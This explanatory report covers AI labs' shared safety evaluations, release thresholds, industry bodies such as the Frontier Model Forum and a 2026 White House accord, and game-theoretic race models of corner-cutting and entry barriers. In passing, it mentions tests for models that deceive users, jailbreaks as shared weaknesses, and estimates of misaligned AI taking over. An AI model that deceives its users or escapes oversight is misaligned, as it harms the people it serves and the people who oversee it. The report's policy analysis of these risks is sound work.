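# Shared safety evaluations and release thresholds among AI labs, and their effects on corner-cutting and smaller entrants

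## What AI labs share on safety, and the two effects claimed for it

A handful of companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Before releasing a new model, each company runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous capabilities (helping someone build a biological weapon, say, or breaking into computer networks) or behaves in unsafe ways, such as deceiving its users. At first each company designed the tests, judged the results and decided when to release on its own. Since 2023 the companies have done some of this work together.

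Supporters expect the cooperation to let a lab be careful without losing ground to its rivals. Critics expect it to raise the cost of entering the market, keep prices up and let the incumbents, the few labs already at or near the frontier of capability, control how quickly customers get better models. They worry most about smaller entrants, developers that want to compete with the incumbents but have far less revenue and computing power.

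### What the labs share, from the least binding to the most

A lab that publishes its test for, say, hacking ability gives its competitors a tool they don't have to use. Labs share findings as well as methods when they do a joint evaluation, which is any safety evaluation that competing labs run on each other's models or design and run together. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. A lab that has heard about a flaw from a competitor will struggle to claim later that it didn't know, although it can still release the model. Sharing findings also carries a commercial risk, because a test that reveals a dangerous capability may alert a rival to a lucrative one.

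Incident exchange, in which labs tell each other about failures, attacks and near misses, belongs at the same level. The main case is an agreement that members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, they share weaknesses in models (including "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern. The Forum's later material separates this exchange from incident reporting, which runs one way, usually from a company to an authority, and from incident response, which means containing an incident once it is found. A lab that cuts corners on its own testing has no obvious reason to disclose this through any of the three, so a well-run exchange could keep every member better informed without revealing the corner-cutting.

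A release threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a lab must add safeguards or hold a model back, so it directly constrains the lab's business. It becomes a shared threshold when several labs adopt the same one. The closest example concerns biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) have each published a framework that ties extra safeguards to a model's ability to help people make such weapons. But each company wrote its own wording, measures its own models against it and can rewrite it, so the thresholds are similar but aren't an agreement. A fully shared threshold would be a common rule, meaning one limit or requirement that binds every competing lab.

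Pacing applies to research as well as release. Labs deliberately slow capability development so that safety work can catch up. So far it consists mostly of proposals and promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI, all supported his call for stronger safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. A single lab can slow down without asking anyone, but an agreement among several raises an antitrust question because competitors are deciding together how late a product will arrive. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver to cover coordination on safety, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies could work together on safety without one.

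Any of these practices can involve a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or checks how it handles safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in response to Amodei's essay that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in such evaluators.

### Two chains of cause and effect

Supporters of common testing rules argue that they reduce corner-cutting, which means doing less testing or safeguarding than a lab would choose if its rivals were equally careful. Suppose a lab has finished a model but has doubts about it that two more months of testing might settle. If a rival releases a comparable model in that time, the lab will lose customers, some of them permanently. So it tests for only two weeks. The rival does the same for the same reason, and both test less than they would have liked. If a common rule required two months of testing from every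 lab, the two would release in the same order, only later, and neither would have reason to cut testing short for fear of losing customers to the other.

This argument depends on three conditions. First, fear of rivals has to be the reason labs test too little. A lab may instead think its model is harmless, or may not know how to test for the danger it worries about. Second, the rule has to cover the rival that the lab fears. An agreement among three American companies does little for a lab that mainly worries about a fourth company, or a Chinese one. Third, the labs need a way to check on each other, because otherwise each will wonder whether the others are keeping their promise.

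The critics start with the cost of compliance. Much of it is fixed, meaning it does not depend on how much a firm sells, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If test staff, secure facilities and an outside auditor cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Incumbents also tend to write the requirements, and they are likely to base them on things they already do, which makes their own extra cost smaller still. Some firms that would have entered the market therefore stay out. With fewer competitors, incumbents can charge higher prices and take longer to bring improvements to customers.

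Well-meaning engineers who write down their own good practice can keep smaller firms out without intending to. When a firm does gain an advantage by supporting a rule that costs its competitors more than itself, economists call this raising rivals' costs. This argument also has weak points. A developer that must already spend heavily on chips may hardly notice the cost of testing, and the rule may exempt small firms. Keeping firms out weakens competition only if they would have put real pressure on the incumbents' prices, which is far from certain for a company that was already struggling to raise money.

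The two claims can both be true, because the first concerns how existing labs behave and the second concerns who gets to compete with them. One rule could lead OpenAI and Google to test for longer and, in the same year, lead a would-be competitor to give up. Both effects occur because the rule applies to everyone. Exempting small developers would spare them the fixed cost, but if one of them got close to the frontier, the labs still under the rule would again have to fear a fast and unconstrained rival.

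Both claims could also be false. A voluntary rule might be too loose to change any lab's behaviour and cost too little to hold back any newcomer. But if incumbents set the requirement at their existing practice, only newcomers have to spend more, as the critics claim, and incumbents test no more than before, which undermines the supporters' claim. Evidence on whether incumbents had to change anything is therefore useful to both sides.

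### The four outcomes and how to measure them

The argument turns on four outcomes: corner-cutting, entry, prices and the pace of improvement.

Corner-cutting is the hardest to observe because it is defined relative to something that did not happen, so a short testing period does not prove it. Measuring it would require comparing a lab's testing with what the same lab did when its rivals faced the same requirement. The comparison would cover the days between finishing a model and releasing it, the hours that outside testers had with it, and the safeguards in place at launch. If a lab shortens its tests just as a competitor prepares a launch, that is also evidence of corner-cutting, but it is weaker because other things may have changed in the same weeks.

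To measure the effect on entry, a researcher can count the smaller developers that start to offer models near the frontier, and those that give up trying, before and after a requirement takes effect. If the requirement applies only above a certain size, the researcher can also compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. The total number of AI start-ups is a poor measure because many of them build products on an incumbent's model and never train their own.

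Prices should be compared at a fixed level of capability, because the list price of the newest model also reflects its quality. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so a suitable measure is the price per million tokens for a model that reaches a given score on a given test. Critics could still be right if this price falls, because they claim that prices stay higher than they would have been with more competitors. Profit margins, or a comparison between markets with and without the requirement, would come closer to testing that claim.

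The pace of improvement includes both how fast the labs' best models get better and how long a finished model waits before customers can use it. A release threshold mainly affects the wait, which can be measured in weeks from completion to release. Pacing affects development itself, and its effect would show in the yearly gain in test scores, ideally including those of models that labs use only internally. Pace is also the only outcome on which the two sides disagree about which direction is good. Advocates of pacing want slower development and critics count it as a loss to customers, so measuring a delay cannot settle the disagreement without also knowing what the lab did with the extra time.

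### The bodies as they stood in December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest and least binding of the joint bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 as an industry-funded non-profit. Its three stated tasks, none of which gives it authority over any company's releases, are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

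Amazon and Meta joined the founders later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names board members from all six companies, and its *Membership* page lists the same six as members. Under the conditions on that page, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This is relevant to the critics' claim, because a company still trying to reach that position can't take part when members work out what good practice is. The exclusion matters less than it would if the Forum's output were compulsory.

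Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives further details, which are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. The body's working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms large and small regulate themselves.

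*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what was known about the proposed body by late September. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but turned to a body of their own after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no reliable report of a launch had appeared by mid-October. If the plan goes ahead as described, three incumbents will write the test standards and choose who may audit against them, which is the arrangement the critics object to. It could also come closer to a common rule than anything the labs have tried, if other developers join.

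The third arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has signatures and a timetable. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It runs to a single page, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as voluntary. The signatories promised four layers of control:

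1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
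4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

All four layers concern how a company supervises itself. None sets a capability level at which a company must hold a model back, so the Accord contains no release threshold. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Two signatories could therefore both comply while testing different things to different depths. This does little to reassure a lab that fears being overtaken. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from the Accord that leaves room for firmer requirements: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

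According to CNA (2026), members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker, saying the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same day. The companies at the December meeting included SpaceX in place of xAI, which was among the signatories.

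Ten AI companies and six governments, including Canada and France, have signed a newer, broader declaration that BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* calls the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed. So did Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, which are much closer in size to the smaller entrant critics describe than anyone in the Forum or the Accord. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, and it remains unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

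## Race models of when a common rule reduces corner-cutting

Supporters of common rules say that labs test less than they would like because they fear a rival will get ahead. Several researchers have turned this claim into mathematical games in which each lab makes the choice that is best for it, given what the others choose. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. Researchers can use these models to work out what must be true for a common rule to help, but not how much it would help in the real industry, because they assume most of the inputs.

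### A race in which safety costs a team its place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple race model that later papers still cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

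A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The quantity e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI becomes more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), where the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). That probability rises with the number of teams and with enmity (e), and falls as skill matters more (higher µ), because a team then gains less by dropping a precaution.

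All the teams cut safety by the same amount, so they gain nothing from the added risk, and each still wins with probability 1/n, as if all had been fully safe. A rule requiring s = 1 of everyone would remove the danger without changing any team's chance of winning. This is the supporters' basic argument, but the model favors it by assuming that the rule imposes no burden, that every team obeys it, and that teams cut safety only because they fear losing.

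Teams usually know something about capabilities, and that makes the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, and it matters for any arrangement that lets labs learn how capable their rivals' models are.

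Adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five.

This race model has no timeline and each team chooses its safety level only once, so the model can't represent a team finishing two months late or responding to what a rival does.

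### What a month of delay has to buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the model. It follows several labs through a period of fast AI development, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It chooses one capability research share for the whole period, while its safety share stays at 5%. If it puts 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

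A catastrophe at any one lab ends the business of all of them. The danger, or hazard, comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers both parts. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each new capability level, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the total risk.

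Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay removes "the value of a month". A lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a hurdle, which for a racing lab is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers profits now to profits a month later. The market leader wins a commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

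Finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a lab: 0.25% because its profits come sooner, and 2.5% because it becomes more likely to win the prize (0.075 × 2 × 0.5, divided by 3). A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if a third of the value of a joint delay is at least 2.75%, which means the full value must be at least 8.25% (Gan rounds this to 8.3%). Of that 8.25%, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard that the lab leaves out of its calculation, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

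A common rule in this model is a single research share that binds every lab. The labs then all finish at the same time, and one wins the prize however fast they go, so competition no longer gives any lab a reason to hurry. The full hazard also counts. The hurdle falls to the discount rate of 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of its previous level.

In the baseline, racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint profits nearly halts this research, cutting its share to 0.06%. The race then takes 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the probability falls only to 47%.

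Gan's rule is therefore a form of pacing and resembles neither a shared test nor a release threshold. Because he fixes the safety share, labs in his model can't skimp on safety work and can only err by going too fast. His results support the claim that competition distorts a lab's choices, but they provide little direct evidence about how long a lab tests a finished model.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the discount rate and the prize share are assumptions. Gan set κ to the value at which racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research, rather than measuring it, so the 7.5 points are whatever the other two motives leave unexplained. He acknowledges this and concludes only that discounting and uncounted hazard, which add up to 0.75% a month, can't explain labs that race when a month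 of delay is worth 8.3%.

Many readers will find 75% too high. Gan repeats the exercise with 25%, a probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for misaligned AI taking over before 2100.

| | 75% assumed risk | 25% assumed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, racing | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of catastrophe, common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
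| Racing lab's hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Part of the gap in risk due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

The last row is an average because the share of the gap due to rivalry for the prize depends on whether that rivalry is removed before or after the uncounted hazard. In the 75% case, removing the rivalry first closes 91% of the gap, and removing it second closes 39%. In the 25% case, a common rule still removes most of the risk, but the rivalry accounts for less than half of the gap.

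Gan's calibration fails if the assumed risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of κ then makes 50% the labs' equilibrium choice. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. These aren't directly comparable with Gan's because they don't assume a fast takeoff, but his numbers are of little use to a reader who thinks the risk is in that range.

### One careful lab, more safety work and the White House Accord

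If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would occur if all three labs followed the rule. A lab that makes a milder cut on its own, to a research share of 10%, achieves 30% of the reduction that a common limit of 10% would. Gan gives these figures only for the case where the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%.

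The rivals' response also depends on how the market divides its rewards. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and they speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change the rivals' speed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If one firm can convince the others that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down as well, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the work. All of them can end up better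 off, but only if the commitment is credible. A lab that can rewrite its own policy at any time will have trouble making such a commitment.

Gan also models a rule that requires more safety work without limiting speed, which is closer to what the labs have agreed to so far. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs offset part of the gain by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

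Those two shares add up to 100%, so the labs would have no computing power left for customers. They accept this only because their payoff does not include revenue from customers. Labs that needed the income would be less able to speed up, and the extra safety work might then reduce the risk by more than Gan calculates.

A second version avoids that extreme. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. At this and the higher productivity levels he tries, faster racing offsets 26% to 34% of the gain.

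Gan applies these results to the White House Accord, whose audits and internal controls set no limit on speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before and still faces the hurdle of 8.3% a month. The audits can reduce risk if they lead labs to do more or better safety work, within the limits just described. Turning the four layers of control into law would make them binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

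This conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the set-up. Each lab in the model chooses only its research share, which the Accord doesn't mention. The model has no separate decision to release a finished product, so it can't represent an auditor whose objections delay a launch. It also doesn't show whether the audits would work. It is useful for showing that requiring labs to be safer is a different policy from limiting their speed, and that racing labs can undo part of the safety requirement's effect.

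### When labs hold back without an enforcer

In Gan's model, labs would break a voluntary pledge to slow down. Each would gain by speeding up again, and the others could not respond because every lab sets its research share only once. Real labs can watch each other and react. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses competition between AI developers but does not include a formal model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives exact conditions under which two firms that care only about profit hold back without being forced to.

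At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When both firms are pacing, they develop at speed g and stay level with the threshold.

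A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. Two comparisons using the "effective hazard" divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual risk.

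When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster, so neither has a reason to want restraint. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the rival no longer is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

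Between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead will race if it expects its rival to race whatever happens, because it earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing straight away and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. If it expected the rival to pace after drawing level, it would slow down.

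A common rule helps most in this middle region. It can work by settling what each firm expects of the other, since neither wants to depart from restraint once both expect it. The firms can also support the arrangement by threatening that both will race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever each firm earns at least as much from pacing as from racing. Where the danger is lower, the firms would rather race, so a rule needs an outside enforcer. The public might still want a rule there, because a disaster in this model costs a firm only its future profits, and a risk that is acceptable to the firms could be far too high for everyone else.

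Restraint also has to start early. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it races forever, even under the strategy that leads to pacing in other cases, because it would lose too much growth during a long wait while the danger continued.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more willing to pace when safety progresses faster, when risk is higher, and when they are more patient. Faster safety progress moves the threshold faster, so firms give up less by staying level with it. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing harder. Joint safety research by the labs would probably reduce risk in both models, but it would also help labs restrain themselves only in Fudenberg and Koh's.

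Other authors doubt that danger deters firms from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that higher catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which competitors launch a technology whose expected value to society is negative. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly find that once the number of firms passes a critical threshold, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm has more influence over its fate because the leader's restraint can keep the whole industry out of danger, which is more plausible with two firms than with ten.

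### What rivals can see of each other

Threatening to race after any departure works only if firms notice departures. Labs use models internally before selling them, and rivals may see only the models on sale. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival learns of this only after the lag, L, when the cheating firm has a lead of L(1 − g). If the lag is six months and safety progresses at half of full speed, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but the cheating firm stays ahead because both are moving at the same speed. In the middle region, when the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than a certain limit. No lag is short enough to sustain pacing in the low-hazard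 region, but pacing can survive any lag when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff.

The authors conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through a third-party evaluator inside the company. They mention METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A joint evaluation of models already on the market would help much less, because it would not shorten the lag. This version of the race model leaves out the risk from internal use, though, because it assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it.

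*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a firm that stops needs its rival to notice. Both firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't restart. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop there knows that the other will follow immediately.

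Firms may fail to stop when they are slow to detect each other's moves. A firm that stops stays at its current level, while a rival that continues takes its profits and prolongs the danger. If detection is slow enough, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even where perfect visibility would have prevented it. When detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

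The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm in the model may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Better detection can then make outcomes worse before it improves them, because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops. Partial monitoring could therefore disappoint the labs that adopt it.

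The apparent conflict between these results and Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger comes from what firms can do with the information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are, chooses a safety level once and can never respond to theirs, so it can use the information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they see to respond to each other's behaviour. Together, the models suggest that labs gain from showing rivals that they are keeping to an agreement, and that without any agreement, showing rivals how close the race is may be harmful. Most capability evaluations would reveal both whether labs are keeping to an agreement and how close the race is.

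### The number of labs and the case for keeping newcomers out

If rivalry causes the danger, fewer rivals might reduce it, which would turn the critics' complaint about entry into an argument for barriers. Gan's baseline points that way:

| Number of racing labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
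| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a lab gives every lab less reason to hold back. Each has one more competitor to take the prize from, and its own speed accounts for a smaller part of the industry's hazard.

The second effect depends on a questionable assumption. In the baseline, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs accounts for a quarter of it, and each of three labs for a third. Gan also tries giving each lab its own fixed amount of hazard. By his formula, the hurdle then peaks at about 8.3% with three labs and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so labs may put less into research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs are creating it. He presents that as a numerical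 result, not a general law.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a similar result with a different setup. Gan gives each additional lab its own computing power, while they divide a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms. They find that the firms then shift more of it from safety to speed, which raises total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Their list of policies that can improve welfare in some environments includes consolidation, and Dziuda talks about limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. When there are few firms, extra resources can make each one safer, because it has enough for both speed and safety. The list also includes a cautious public project, which would add a competitor, so what a newcomer does with its resources matters as well as the number of firms.

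None of this is a good case for keeping out smaller entrants. Every lab in Gan's model is at the frontier and has the same computing power, so the fourth lab in his table does not represent a company with a fraction of the incumbents' resources. Suppose that such a company finishes two years after three evenly matched leaders. Gan's formula for the contest, with his baseline values, then gives it about a 5% chance of the prize, and the leaders' gain from finishing a month earlier stays at almost exactly 2.5%. (Gan does not report this calculation himself.) Excluding the company would therefore barely reduce the pressure to race. A newcomer that could really catch up would affect the race more, but it would also be the one that critics most want in the market.

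Reducing the number of labs lowers risk much less than a common rule does. Going from three racing labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule lowers it to 6% with all three still competing. In Gan's baseline, the best common research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab brings its own hazard, though, an extra lab adds some risk even under a common rule.

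Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium helps the firm that is behind. When the leader slows down, the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. A rule that applied only at the frontier would let other developers catch up, but one that held every developer to the same rate of progress would preserve the incumbents' advantage, as critics of pacing fear. The game has only two firms, however, and both are in it from the start.

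These models can't be used to estimate what barriers to entry would cost customers; that requires other economic models. Gan's model leaves out prices and demand. He points out that a common rule frees computing power for customers at a given level of capability, but that this alone does not show they would be better off.

Gan also finds that the race can end without excluding anyone if every lab publishes its capability findings fully and immediately. All labs then work from a single shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and any research a lab does changes everyone's timetable and hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, and total research effort falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule. Removing the contest but keeping separate frontiers would leave effort at 0.33%.

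The labs currently share much less than this. They exchange safety findings and reports of weaknesses, but the result holds only if they give away the discoveries that make their products better. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would restore part of the head start. Gan's model also doesn't account for foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. It assumes that labs pay nothing extra to contribute to the common frontier, whereas a real company that could never get ahead might decide not to fund the research.

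## Economic models of standards, entry, prices and the pace of improvement

The race models mostly leave out prices and entry, which economists have studied in separate models of minimum standards, or rules that bar any product below a set quality. These models deal with doctors, cars and airlines rather than AI labs, and quality in them means whatever buyers will pay more for. Some of what safety evaluations check is quality in this sense, such as whether an outsider can trick an AI model into leaking a customer's data. The danger that a stranger will use an AI model to build a weapon is not, because it falls on people who didn't buy the product.

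### When buyers can't judge quality

Suppose three labs sell one licence each. Their models are worth 100, 80 and 30 to a buyer and cost 75, 60 and 10 to supply. Buyers can't tell the models apart, so they will pay only the average value, which is 70. The lab with the best model leaves because 70 doesn't cover its cost. The remaining two models are worth 55 on average, which doesn't cover the second lab's cost, so it leaves too. Only the worst model stays on sale, at a price of 30, and its sale creates a gain of 20 (value minus cost). A rule barring any model worth less than 80 would remove the worst model. Buyers would then pay 90, the two better labs would stay, and the total gain would rise to 45.

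In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to deteriorate when sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases. He also found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the example above, the best lab would have a reason to do this because, if it wrote the rule, it could set the minimum at 100 and become the only seller. Its profit would rise from 15 to 25, while the total gain would fall from 45 to 25.

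According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through the mathematics, a standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and better quality is cheap to supply. Where practical, certification would probably be better than a ban, because buyers could still knowingly choose the cheap product. That advice suits a hospital choosing software but works less well for weapons risks, because a certificate doesn't protect the people whom a buyer of the uncertified model might attack.

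Leland's results also depend on his assumptions about suppliers. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger confirmed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a standard may or may not help. When he assumed that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease, it was no longer true that markets generally supply too little quality or that licensing is always desirable.

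Firms that sell repeatedly to the same customers have another reason to keep quality high, because a bad reputation would lose them profitable future sales. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that competition for customers can push prices so low that firms lose this reason. An industry association that sets standards and punishes members who break them can then keep quality up. Kranton notes that European associations have also been able to limit entry, so the same body could both maintain quality, as supporters of common rules hope, and keep out new firms, as critics fear. Her result also complicates the critics' argument about prices, because customers who pay a high price may be paying partly for careful work.

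Smaller firms can gain from a shared standard when one firm's failure damages everyone's reputation. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, found that small and high-cost groups of producers benefit most from a common regime. A little-known AI developer might benefit in the same way if it can afford to comply.

### How a standard affects firms already in the market

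Rival firms often choose different levels of quality because selling identical products would force them to compete on price. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled a standard that forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller already meets the standard, but it improves too, to keep its product distinct. It can't restore the old gap, because each further step up in quality costs more than the last. With the products closer in quality, price competition intensifies and the price of a given level of quality falls. In the model, every customer gains and more people buy.

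Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption by having firms choose how much to supply, with the price adjusting until everything sells. He found that even a mild standard then lowers total welfare. Firms that compete this way put less pressure on each other's prices, so they have less reason to keep their products far apart in quality. A standard that narrows the quality gap therefore benefits customers less.

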